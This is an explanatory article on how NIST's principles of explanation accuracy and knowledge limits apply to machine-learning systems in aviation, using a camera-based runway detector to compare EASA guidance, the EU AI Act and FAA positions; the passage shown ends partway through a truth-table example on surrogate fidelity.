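# Explanation accuracy and knowledge limits as requirements for explainable AI in aviation

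## What do explanation accuracy and knowledge limits mean, and where do they come from?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that studies how to show people how, or why, a computer system arrived at its output. It grew up around machine learning, in which an algorithm works out a program's rules from examples instead of engineers writing them by hand. Such a program can perform well even when its designers cannot tell why it gave a particular result. In aviation this is a regulatory problem as well as a technical one, because an aircraft may not carry passengers until an authority has certified, based on the manufacturer's evidence, that the design and its systems meet the safety rules.

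In September 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement institute with no authority over aircraft, published four principles for explainable AI, including explanation accuracy and knowledge limits. Explanation accuracy means that an explanation must correctly reflect how the system produced its output. Knowledge limits means that a system must operate only in the conditions its designers built it for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

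A camera-based system that finds the runway during an approach can serve as an example. A camera in the aircraft's nose photographs the ground ahead, and a neural network marks the runway in each picture. Other software uses those marks to compute whether the aircraft is left or right of the centreline and whether it is too high or too low. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on a very large set of stored numbers, called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network. They run it on pictures in which people have already marked the runway, measure the error, adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeat. With each answer, the network also gives a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. In this example, the designers also add an explanation, a coloured overlay on the parts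 of the picture that most influenced the answer.

### The four principles

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the following for any system that its makers intend, or a rule requires, to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes, or both.
- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
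- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or accurately reflects the system's process, or both.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under its design conditions "and when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output".

They define three terms first. An explanation is the evidence, support or reasoning related to an output or a process. An output is the outcome of a task or the action a machine takes in performing it, such as refusing a loan or steering a driverless car. The process is the procedures, design and workflow that underlie the system, including the documentation and information about the data used to develop it.

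These definitions are deliberately broad. The overlay on the runway picture explains an output. A file listing the airports, seasons and cameras behind the training pictures would also seem to count, as an explanation of the process, although no pilot will see it. NIST's August 2020 draft defined output more narrowly, as the result of a query. Boggs (2020), commenting for the technology contractor Leidos, objected that this left out robots and autonomous vehicles, which act without waiting for a user's question. The final definition includes actions, so it fits a runway finder, which produces an answer for every camera frame without being asked.

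The explanation principle requires a system to give reasons but sets no standard for their quality. A system that gave fluent, plausible but false reasons could satisfy both this principle and the requirement that explanations be meaningful, and only the explanation accuracy principle would rule it out.

### Accurate explanations and accurate decisions

Phillips and colleagues separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is simply whether the output is right. The two can come apart in either direction, so there are four possible combinations. For the runway finder they might look like this:

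| | Explanation true | Explanation false |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | The marks fit the runway. The overlay highlights the painted threshold stripes, and the network did rely on them. | The marks fit the runway. The overlay highlights the stripes, but the network relied on a road that runs beside the runway. |
| **Output wrong** | The marks lie on a taxiway. The overlay highlights the taxiway's edge lines, and the network did rely on them. | The marks lie on a taxiway. The overlay highlights some white paint that could pass for threshold stripes, but the network relied on the edge lines. |

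A right output with a false explanation is probably the hardest of these to catch, because every test of the output counts it as a success and the overlay seems to confirm that the network has learned what a runway is. The fault appears only at an airport with no road beside the runway. If the output is wrong but the explanation is true, the designer can see the taxiway lines highlighted and knows which pictures to add to the training set. If both are wrong, the explanation adds to the harm by giving the pilot a reason to accept a bad answer. Phillips and colleagues describe the same danger in face recognition, where an algorithm might show a human examiner which parts of two faces are useful for comparing them. If it picks out the wrong parts, the examiner may decide wrongly.

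Explanation accuracy is harder to measure than decision accuracy. An engineer can check the runway finder's decisions by comparing its marks with the surveyed position of the runway. There is no similar record of what the network relied on, which is what the explanation was supposed to provide. Phillips and colleagues could therefore point to established measures of decision accuracy, but they reported that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

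People do not do well by this standard either. Phillips and colleagues review experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants gave reasons for selections they had never made, and studies in which people misreported the facial features they use to identify someone. They conclude that people can be highly accurate at a task and still be unable to say how they do it. NIST leaves open whether machines should get the same latitude, and notes that opinions differ on how much better than people machines ought to be.

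An explanation can also fall short by leaving things out. One of NIST's examples is the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which gives an action and a reason but omits why the forecasters issued the warning. It would score poorly on some measures of accuracy, but it is the right explanation for someone who has to take shelter. A pilot on final approach is in a similar position. NIST's explanation accuracy principle is flexible about how much detail an accurate explanation must contain, because a full account of the processing may be of no use to its reader. This flexibility makes it harder to test a system against the principle, since the line between a simplified explanation and a misleading one depends on who is reading.

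### Two ways to reach a knowledge limit

The knowledge limits requirement covers cases where a system should not answer. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a system that classifies birds by species. If the system receives a photograph of an apple, it should respond that it found no bird and cannot answer, because the input is outside its domain. If the photograph shows a bird too blurred to identify, the input is within the domain, but the system's confidence in its best answer falls below an internal threshold. The system can then report that the photograph contains a bird but that the image quality is too low to identify the species.

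For the runway finder, a picture taken over open water is like the apple, because it contains no runway. A picture of a runway half hidden in fog is like the blurred bird.

Boggs argued that the blurred bird shows an information limit rather than a knowledge limit, because the picture does not contain enough to support a reliable answer, whatever the system has learned. His example of a true knowledge limit was a sharp photograph of a species the system never learned to recognise. The input is a bird and the picture is good, but the answer will still be unreliable. NIST kept the blurred bird and its division into two cases in the final text.

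His distinction matters more in aviation than the bird guide may suggest. Fog degrades the image, and the confidence score may well drop. If a network trained only on paved runways is shown a grass strip, the image is still clear, and the score is not guaranteed to drop. NIST's scheme can cover this case by treating the grass strip as outside the domain, like the apple, but only if the designers defined the domain narrowly enough, as "paved runways with standard markings in daylight" and not as "runways". In practice, the principle therefore depends heavily on how the designers describe, long before the flight, the conditions for which the learned part is designed. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain.

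NIST's wording also suits aviation because it covers cases in which a system was not designed "or approved" to operate. Under this wording, darkness would be a knowledge limit for a runway finder that works well at night but lacks approval for night approaches.

### From "or" to "and"

The August 2020 draft, as reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020), said a system was to operate only under its design conditions "or when the system reaches a sufficient confidence in its output". The final text replaces "or" with "and", requiring both conditions. Phillips and colleagues repeat this stricter version later in their report and number the two conditions.

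Read literally, the draft allowed a system to operate if it was within its design conditions or if its confidence was high enough. A runway finder outside its design conditions could mark a straight stretch of motorway as a runway and still comply, as long as its confidence score was high, say 0.97. It could also comply while giving guidance with a score of 0.2, if the weather and the airport were on the approved list. Both cases violate the final wording.

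In a public comment, Tsuei (2020) asked NIST to consider replacing "or" with "and", especially for safety-critical systems. She was a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and worked on verifying and validating autonomous systems at the aerospace company Northrop Grumman. Her reason was that machine learning theory assumes the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. A model may do well on other inputs, but she regarded such successes as coincidences that call for extra testing. She compared them with off-the-shelf parts used in an aircraft in ways they were not designed for, which need additional tests for certification. She also warned that the confidence scores of modern networks can be well above their accuracy, so a high score is a poor substitute for operating within the design conditions.

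Hyatt (2020) proposed another version of the same line. He too wanted the design conditions to apply in every case, but he would have allowed a system to answer while unsure if it attached a well-calibrated estimate of its uncertainty, meaning one that matches how often it is wrong. He argued that a person who must take a calculated risk can often do more with a partial answer than with none. NIST's final wording does not include that option. In the final report, NIST thanks everyone who sent comments but does not attribute the "and" to any of them, so it is unknown whether Tsuei's letter influenced the change.

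The explanation accuracy requirement also changed between the versions, but it became looser. The draft required the explanation to reflect the system's process for generating the output, while in the final text it may reflect the reason for the output instead. The final text also drops the word "all" from the draft's call for reasons for "all outputs".

### NIST's reservations

Phillips and colleagues did not write a standard for certifying products. They acknowledge that not every AI system needs explanations and that the metrics for an explanation's accuracy "may not be universal or absolute". Their survey of evaluation methods leaves out knowledge limits because they knew of only limited work on developing or evaluating them. This omission is serious for aviation because a safety authority would want evidence that a system stops when it should, and in 2021 the institute that proposed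 the requirement had no test for it to recommend.

They also state that the principles do not apply to a system's use in deployment. This is hard to reconcile with knowledge limits, which is a rule about when a system operates. Most likely, the principles describe properties to build in and measure, and others are meant to write the operating rules.

Some of this caution was there from the start. In NIST's news release on the draft, Phillips said he did not think anyone yet knew the right benchmarks for explainability. Lang, commenting on the draft for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, warned against using the principles prematurely as a basis for testing or certification, because nobody could yet quantify them and nobody had rigorously vetted them for that purpose. The council's members have an interest in avoiding new tests, but the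 objection is consistent with what NIST concedes about metrics. Brown (2020), also commenting, for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, asked NIST to stress how much research on knowledge limits was still needed.

### Why avionics took an interest

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, applied the principles to avionics while they were still in draft. It used them to examine a problem that conventional aircraft software does not have.

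According to the survey, European rules require avionic systems to perform their intended function safely under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. For software, manufacturers usually show this by following the industry standard known as DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. Engineers first write down what the software must do, then write code to meet those requirements and record which code meets which requirement. Reviewers can use this record to check that every requirement has matching code and that every line of code traces back to a requirement.

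For the runway finder, this fails at the first step. Vidot and colleagues, who also use runway detection as an example, argue that no text or model can list every way a runway may look under all sensor errors, weather and light. Developers therefore collect pictures, possibly millions of them, and rely on the data to complete the specification. Training turns the pictures into weights, and no one can say which requirement a particular weight implements. A reviewer can no longer use the links to show that the implementation is complete. The usual activities also cannot rule out unintended behaviour, which may come from mislabelled pictures, biased data or a poor learning process. These problems arise even in the simplest case, the only one Vidot and colleagues consider, where the network learns from labelled data before installation and does not change afterwards.

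They are interested in explanation because of this loss. They argue that conventional code needs no separate explanation because requirements and links already account for every line. Explanations could restore some of the missing confidence where machine learning breaks this chain and the function is critical enough.

They rightly present this as a possibility, because an explanation covers less than a trace. The trace covers the whole program before it flies. An overlay explains the result for only one picture, and even a thousand accurate overlays do not rule out a strange result on the next frame. Such explanations add evidence about how the network behaves, but they cannot replace the trace on their own. The argument also depends on the explanations being accurate. If a manufacturer offers a certification authority explanations in place of part of the trace, and they are false, the authority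 approves the system based on an incorrect description of it.

Vidot and colleagues name four parties who could need an explanation. The designer wants one to debug the system during development. The authorities and the investigator would use one to find out what went wrong after trouble in flight. The pilot may want a justification before acting on the system's output.

Designers, investigators and pilots need different explanations from the runway finder. A designer can spend a week on one misplaced mark and will want all the available detail. An investigator has as much time but only the data that the aircraft recorded, so an explanation is lost unless it was stored or can be recomputed from that data. The pilot has seconds and needs something closer to the tornado warning. One explanation is unlikely to serve all three, but the shorter versions must still be true, and the pilot is the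 least able to check them.

Vidot and colleagues describe the knowledge limits principle differently from NIST. In their summary, a system that follows it is aware of its domain of use and "should not give an explanation when the input is out of scope". NIST says the system should withhold the answer. It already held this position in 2020, when it explained that a system without sufficient confidence should not supply a decision (AIwire, 2020). The survey's sentence is a passing summary and perhaps only a slip, but a runway finder designed to follow it could keep marking a runway in fog while the explanation overlay went blank. The pilot would then be following guidance without reasons when it was least reliable. A system built to NIST's text would remove the guidance and keep the explanation, telling the pilot that it had identified no runway because visibility was too low.

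## What do aviation authorities require?

NIST's principles are voluntary, but an aircraft manufacturer must satisfy the authority that certifies its aircraft. In the European Union, that is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which has published detailed guidance on machine learning. The guidance is relevant to both principles but is much more specific about knowledge limits than about explanation accuracy. EASA has not yet made any of it binding.

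### Which texts bind and which only guide

European aviation law is based on the Basic Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139. The European Commission adopts more detailed regulations under it, including No 748/2012 on initial airworthiness, which would govern an application to approve the runway finder. These regulations are binding. EASA issues certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, which describe how to satisfy the law. A company applying for approval (the applicant) may propose another way if it can persuade EASA that the result is as safe.

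The machine-learning guidance ranks lower still. In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on "Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications", which it describes as a first set of usable objectives and not as definitive guidance. The numbered objectives set out what the applicant "should" do, and many come with an "anticipated" means of compliance, which sketches how an applicant might show that it has met the objective. The paper has no legal force of its own, but EASA can bring parts of it into a certification project through a Certification Review Item, which makes those objectives hard for that applicant to avoid. A Certification Review Item is a document that settles how a particular design will meet the rules.

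EASA has since published two drafts. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, proposes rules. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026, extends the guidance.

### Domains, levels and limits on criticality

EASA uses the term "AI/ML constituent" for a trained model and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. In the runway finder, the constituent consists of the network, the code that crops and scales each picture, and the code that turns the marks into a position. EASA calls the larger system, which also includes the camera and the cockpit display, the "AI-based system".

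The system and the constituent each have their own set of operating conditions. The operational domain (OD) covers the conditions in which the whole system is meant to function, such as weather and geography. Aviation has always recorded such conditions, but EASA considers the existing practice too informal for AI. The operational design domain (ODD) refines the OD for the constituent, because a learned model needs far more detail than a system description normally gives. The runway finder's OD might be "daylight approaches to paved runways in visibility above five kilometres". Its ODD would add whatever else changes the image, such as the height of the sun, the distance to the threshold, wear on the paint and water on the surface. Each of these needs a range, and some ranges depend on other conditions. For instance, the lowest acceptable height of the sun may depend on the runway's direction.

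The ODD then determines which pictures the developers must collect, and EASA calls a correct and complete ODD a prerequisite for good data. This work is part of learning assurance, EASA's answer to the loss of traceability that Vidot and colleagues described. The applicant carries out planned activities to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, rather than tracing code to requirements. It must also show that the constituent performs as specified, works on inputs that were not used in training and remains robust. EASA regards explanations as an addition to this work and considers explainability "impractical" without the confidence that learning assurance provides.

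How much explanation a pilot needs depends on how much authority the system has. Issue 02 sorts applications into levels, which the runway finder could fit as follows:

| Level | Division of work | Possible runway finder | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI adds information; the human decides and acts | Draws its marks on a display | Nothing beyond existing flight-deck rules |
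| 1B | The AI helps the human choose | Recommends landing or going around | Needed to support the decision |
| 2A | The AI acts under human oversight, with a fixed division of tasks | Steers the autopilot while the pilot watches | Needed, within what the pilot has time to absorb |
| 2B | Human and AI share tasks and can redistribute them in flight | Arranges with the pilot who flies which part of the approach | Needed to negotiate and agree |
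| 3A | The AI decides and acts; a human can override it | Lands a drone that someone supervises from the ground | Enough to allow an override |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts alone | Lands with no human involved | None, because there is no end user |

The coloured overlay is therefore optional in the simplest version of the runway finder. At Level 1A, EASA refers the applicant to CS 25.1302, its existing specification for flight deck design on large aeroplanes. The engineers would still need explanations, because EASA expects to require explainability for developers and investigators at every level.

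EASA also limits machine learning by how critical the software is. Aviation software is assigned an assurance level from A (most severe) to E, based on the possible consequences of its failure. EASA will initially accept supervised learning in airborne systems only if no item in the constituent is at level A or B, because it does not yet have means of compliance for some of the harder objectives at those levels. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled training data, the highest level it will accept is D. A runway finder that alone guided an airliner to touchdown in fog would almost certainly be too critical. The first candidates will have to be systems whose errors the pilot or another instrument can catch.

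### Explanations for developers and investigators

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results. It separates the needs of developers, authorities and investigators from those of the end user.

Three objectives deal with explanations for people other than the end user:

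- EXP-01 asks the applicant to identify everyone in this group who needs explanations, with their roles and expected expertise.
- EXP-02 asks it to describe each need. At a minimum, explanations should help to strengthen the link between input and output, to detect bias that remains in the model, and to show the absence of unintended behaviour.
- EXP-03 asks it to "identify and document" the methods that satisfy those needs.

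The methods may explain the model as a whole or a single output. For image networks, EASA mentions pictures of what each filter responds to, and saliency maps, which colour the influential parts of an image as the runway finder's overlay does. EASA calls this list illustrative and expects research to produce better techniques.

None of the three objectives explicitly requires evidence that a chosen method gives true explanations, though they arguably require it indirectly. If the overlay highlights the threshold stripes while the network relies on a road beside the runway, the overlay cannot reveal the bias that EXP-02 is meant to uncover, so the method does not satisfy the need. An assessor could reject the method on that ground, but only after finding out that the overlay was wrong, and the objectives do not require anyone to check.

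EASA's rules for reusing an approved model leave a similar gap. The applicant has to address EXP-03 again if the manufacturer installs the runway finder on another type of aircraft, but EASA expects no change under EXP-03 if the manufacturer moves the network to a different onboard computer. Adapting a network to new hardware can slightly alter its arithmetic. The applicant must verify the adapted model again but need not check whether explanations derived from the old version still describe the new one.

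### Explanations for the pilot

There are more objectives for end users. The applicant should decide what needs explaining for each output (EXP-10). Explanations should be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11), and they should let the recipient judge whether the decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12). They could include the goal of an action, the conditions under which the model was trained, the sources of its data and the weight it gave to each factor. The applicant should also define how detailed the explanation is (EXP-13) and when it appears (EXP-15), and let the user ask for more (EXP-16). If the system allows customisation, users should be able to set the level of detail (EXP-14).

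Because pilots have little time to read, EASA sees no need for a real-time explanation in time-critical situations and allows the system to give one afterwards. It also counts what pilots learn in training as "latent" explainability, because they can use it to work out why the system acted as it did. A pilot who has learnt that taxiway lines sometimes cause errors in the runway finder could recognise such an error even on a display with no overlay.

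This is sensible on final approach, but it makes some explanations impossible to test. The reason the pilot works out may be wrong for this particular picture, and the system has produced nothing to compare it with. Training can only describe how the network usually behaves.

EASA also links the amount of detail to trust. A user who trusts the system may accept a shorter explanation, while one who does not may want more. The paper does not treat trust as the sole aim, and it notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not make anyone trust the system more. Even so, a designer who measured success by pilots' confidence could satisfy much of this guidance with explanations that were persuasive but false.

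### One sentence on validity

Objective EXP-17 should prevent this. For each output relevant to the user's task, the applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation". EASA lists validity as one of five attributes that should make explainability measurable, along with understandability, relevance, level of abstraction and timeliness. It provides anticipated means of compliance for the other four, some of them a page or longer, but none for EXP-17, and the chapter does not explain what makes an explanation valid.

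"Valid" could mean at least three things: that the explanation agrees with what the pilot can see, that it is still current when it reaches the pilot, or that it correctly reflects how the network produced its output. An overlay that highlights the threshold stripes agrees with the view from the cockpit and can appear on time. If the network actually relied on the road, the overlay is invalid only in the third sense, which is the one NIST uses.

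EASA's definition of explainability supports that last reading because it refers to reliable information on how the application produces its results, so an applicant would have good reason to plan for it. But EXP-17 gives no measure, threshold or test, so two applicants could submit very different evidence and both claim to have met the objective. EXP-17 also covers only explanations for end users, and the objectives for developers and investigators contain no equivalent.

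In the same paper, EASA is much more exact about surrogate models, the fast learned imitations that aircraft engineers often use in place of slow physical simulations. The applicant should record the accuracy and fidelity of the original simulation so that it can verify the surrogate's accuracy (Objective SU-01), and should identify and mitigate the extra uncertainty that the surrogate introduces (SU-02). EASA adds that a surrogate should be as accurate as the original is credible, or that the applicant should compensate for the difference. Similar requirements would make sense for an explanation, which also stands in for something too complicated to inspect, although engineers have no original to compare it with.

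EASA allows for applicants who cannot fully meet its objectives. The AI safety risk mitigation part of its framework assumes that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box". In that case, the applicant has to deal with the remaining risk by other means. EASA thus holds that every safety-related AI system should be explainable, but does not assume that every such system will be fully explainable.

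### Confidence and operating conditions

On knowledge limits EASA says much more. The applicant first defines the OD and the operational limitations in its description of how people will use the system (CO-04). This description should also cover degraded modes, in which the system does not perform as expected. Four objectives then ask for functions that work during operation:

- EXP-04: the system can indicate the level of confidence in the constituent's output, based on actual measurements or on a quantified uncertainty.
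- EXP-05: the system can monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution.
- EXP-06: the system can monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance boundaries.
- EXP-07: the system can monitor whether confidence stays at the specified operational level.

In the runway finder, EXP-05 would apply to a picture taken after sunset, EXP-06 to marks that imply a runway 400 metres wide, and EXP-07 to a low score in haze. Together, EXP-05 and EXP-07 nearly match NIST's final wording, which joins its two conditions with "and", because high confidence does not make an input outside the ODD acceptable.

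EXP-05 is demanding because it refers to distribution. Suppose the ODD allows the sun to be 10 to 60 degrees above the horizon, and the sun was below 15 degrees in one training image in twenty. An airline then uses the system mainly for winter morning flights in the far north. Every image is within range, but most now show a low sun, which was rare in training. A monitor could not detect this from a single image, so it would have to compare many, possibly over months.

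The last two objectives concern the pilot. Training and instructions should include procedures for handling the monitors' output (EXP-18). The pilot should also receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action (EXP-19).

These objectives are less strict than NIST's principle in one respect. The principle requires the system to operate only within its limits, whereas EXP-04 to EXP-07, EXP-18 and EXP-19 require it to detect that it has crossed a limit and the pilot to deal with the result. A runway finder that kept drawing its marks in thick fog, next to a caution message, could satisfy all six. An applicant might well decide after its safety assessment that the marks must disappear, but the wording of these objectives does not require that.

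EXP-04 also does not require the confidence score to be calibrated, although EASA calls calibration important in its discussion of surrogate models. A runway finder that reported 0.95 confidence but was right seven times in ten would still provide "an indication" of confidence, although it would be hard to argue that the indication was based on actual measurements.

### Recording

Under EXP-09, the applicant should provide a means to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. Under EXP-08, the recording should also include the results of the three monitors. EASA intends the recorded data to be used for the operator's routine safety monitoring, the manufacturer's continuing assessment of the design, and official accident investigation.

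Under the anticipated means of compliance, recording should start automatically, no later than when the system starts. The data should let an investigator reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, the interactions with the user and any unexpected behaviour that helps explain the accident. On an aircraft, the recording needs crashworthy memory that keeps its contents for long periods without power.

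Recording the inputs is probably the most useful of these provisions for explanation accuracy. If the recorder has kept the camera pictures and the manufacturer has kept the exact version of the network, an investigator can run the network again and apply explanation methods that did not exist at the time of the flight. If the overlay were saved without its picture, the investigator could see only what the pilot was told.

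### From guidance to proposed rules

EASA is turning its guidance into law through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and divide it into four subtasks. EASA first develops a general framework, then generic means of compliance and guidance. It then adapts the rules for individual aviation domains, first those named in the EU's AI Act and later others such as aerodromes. The regulations it intends to amend include No 748/2012, so the work will eventually cover the runway finder.

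NPA 2025-07 belongs to the general part. EASA presents it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, organisations would have to define each AI system's operational domain and show that the training, validation and test data represent it. They would also have to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records. The proposal addresses uncertain outputs and behaviour on data outside the intended domain. It retains an initial limit on criticality and does not allow systems to learn in operation, so the manufacturer must introduce any new model version through a documented change.

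Much of the material on knowledge limits therefore appears to be on its way into the rules. EASA is less definite on explanations. It calls operational explainability key to ensuring that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely, but does not mention evidence that an explanation matches how the model works. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-related use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Read strictly, this would exclude most neural networks, including the runway finder. The association also warned that an AI system at the edge of its ODD may stop answering or invent a solution without telling the user.

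None of this is in force. Comments on the NPA closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA had also not yet published the second proposal, which will connect the general framework to the individual domains. Until it does, adopting the first proposal would not change the airworthiness rules for the runway finder.

### How the AI Act reaches aircraft

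The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These requirements do not apply directly to manufacturers of aircraft equipment, because Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in products covered by certain older safety laws, including those on civil aviation, from most of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a marked-up copy of proposed amendments to the Act, shows that the amendments would keep this exemption and identifies the few articles that still apply, including Articles 102 to 109.

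For aviation, Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation so that the Commission must take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components. The requirements therefore apply to the runway finder only after EASA and the Commission have turned them into aviation rules, and the wording "take into account" leaves room to adapt them. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) stresses that the Act must be applied coherently with existing certification processes.

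The Act would not settle the question of explanation accuracy even if it applied directly. Its transparency article requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. This is closer to NIST's requirement that explanations be meaningful than to its requirement that they be accurate. EASA's conference paper similarly describes explainability as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. An accurate manual could supply much of this information without explaining why the network marked a particular strip of ground.

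### When the human is remote or absent

Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2, where a human oversees the system. Proposed Issue 03 adds Level 3, which EASA (2026) describes as opening the way to operations in which the end user is "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or knowledge. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August 2026.

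At Level 3A, someone on the ground may be watching several aircraft at once and will need explanations good enough to decide whether to override any of the aircraft. That person cannot check an explanation by looking out of the window, so a false one is more dangerous than it would be in a cockpit. At Level 3B, nobody receives explanations in flight, so their accuracy matters only to developers, authorities and investigators.

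Requirements on knowledge limits become stricter as human involvement decreases. EXP-18 and EXP-19 rely on a trained user to act on a warning. Without a user, no one can act on it, so the system itself has to break off the approach or hand over to another automatic function. Adequate Level 3 guidance will therefore have to specify what the aircraft does after the system detects a limit.

### The United States and the industry standard

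The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its position in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which contains guiding principles and a plan of work but no binding requirements for applicants. The FAA wants to bring AI into the existing aviation safety system gradually, starting with less critical uses, and to rely on industry standards where it can. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. It also warns against describing AI as though it were a person. This advice applies to explanations too, since a message that the runway finder "thought it saw" a runway misdescribes the process.

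In the United States, applicants must meet the general airworthiness rules. For large aeroplanes, these require equipment to perform its intended function under foreseeable operating conditions and the crew to receive the information they need in a clear form. The FAA could use these rules to object to a misleading overlay, as it could to any misleading display. But the rules predate machine learning and include no method for checking whether an overlay reflects what a network did.

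Both authorities look to a joint standard, called ARP6983 by the American standards body SAE and ED-324 by its European counterpart EUROCAE. It is meant to describe a development process for aviation products that contain machine learning, much as DO-178C does for conventional software. When Issue 02 appeared in March 2024, EASA described the standard as still in development and planned to complete its own means of compliance partly from the results. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller from November 2025, still lists the working group among EASA's partners. Such a standard gains regulatory weight when an authority accepts it as a means of compliance. It is also the most likely source of a practical test under EXP-17, since EASA has not provided one.

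### Approvals so far

The guidance has rarely been applied to finished products. Waller's presentation lists visual landing and visual traffic detection, which uses cameras to detect other aircraft, among the concrete uses in aviation. EASA's AI programme manager had suggested that a traffic detector could be certified early in 2026. In September 2026, however, EASA still described AI for aircrew as something industry was exploring, and its paper names no approved system or conditions of approval.

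The systems on show at EASA's AI conference that month were competition entries. AVweb reported that one was a cockpit assistant from Kairós that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Kairós says its software is designed so that crews can trace its reasoning. That is a claim about explanation accuracy, and certifying the software would require deciding what evidence supports it.

More autonomous systems may be a long way off. Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect Level 2 or Level 3A systems to be approved before 2035, and places Level 3B in 2050. If he is right, the first approvals will be for Level 1 systems. EASA asks for no special explanation to the pilot at Level 1A, the lower half of Level 1, so early approvals may provide little experience in judging explanations.

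### The two principles beside the rules

In the table, "in part" means a text addresses the principle but omits something NIST asks for. The European entries come from non-binding guidance.

| NIST principle | Europe: EASA Issue 02 and NPA 2025-07 | United States: FAA |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output | **In part.** EXP-17 asks for a valid explanation to the end user, without a definition or a means of compliance. EXP-03 asks for documented methods. No objective explicitly requires proof that an explanation is true to the model. | **Not at all** in the 2024 roadmap. General rules on flight-deck information apply to an overlay as to any display. |
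| **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only in its design conditions | **In part.** Issue 02 asks for a defined OD and ODD, monitoring of inputs and a warning to the user (CO-04, EXP-05, EXP-19). The NPA would require a defined operational domain. These monitoring objectives do not oblige the system to stop. | **In part.** General rules tie an approval to stated operating limitations. The roadmap adds no requirement for monitoring a learned model's inputs. |
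| **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only with sufficient confidence in its output | **In part.** Issue 02 asks for an indication of confidence and a check against a specified level (EXP-04, EXP-07). The applicant chooses the level, and neither objective requires calibration or withholding the output. | **Not at all** in the 2024 roadmap. |

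## What makes an explanation accurate, and can accuracy be guaranteed?

EASA asks for a "valid" explanation without defining validity, and NIST accepts an explanation that reflects either the reason for an output or the process behind it. An engineer testing the runway finder's overlay needs a more exact standard. At least three are available, and the same explanation can meet one but fail another.

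### Outputs, inputs and mechanism

Fidelity is the easiest standard to measure. Many explanations come from a surrogate, a simpler model that engineers build to imitate the real system and interpret in its place. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. Phillips and colleagues describe the usual test, in which engineers treat the system's outputs as the right answers and score the surrogate against them.

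A stricter standard requires the explanation to name the inputs that determined the output. The runway finder's overlay colours the threshold stripes to mark them as such inputs. The strictest standard requires the explanation to describe the computation that turned the inputs into the output. The record linking requirements to code under DO-178C serves this purpose for conventional software.

NIST's "reason" for an output is closest in meaning to the relevant inputs, while its "process" includes the mechanism and much else, such as documentation. Researchers mostly call explanation accuracy "faithfulness", which is no more precise. Weller, whom Phillips and colleagues quote, compares it to telling "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth" and admits that it is hard to define.

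### A perfect score for a false reason

Suppose the runway finder ends with a small program that accepts or rejects the runway the network has marked. The program receives three signals from earlier image processing, each 1 for yes or 0 for no:

- E: the edge lines are visible.
- T: the threshold markings are visible.
- H: the horizon is consistent with the apparent slope of the runway.

The program accepts the runway only if E and T are both 1. It never reads H.

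T and H always agree in the test pictures because haze hid either both the markings and the horizon or neither. An analyst who cannot see the code fits a surrogate to the test results and gets the rule "accept if E and H". This rule gives the same output as the code for every test picture, so its fidelity is 100%.

| E | T | H | System | Surrogate "E and H" | Occurs in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
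| 0 | 0 | 0 | reject | reject | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | reject | reject | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | reject | reject | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | reject | reject | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | reject | reject | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | reject | **accept** | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | accept | **reject** | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | accept | accept | yes |

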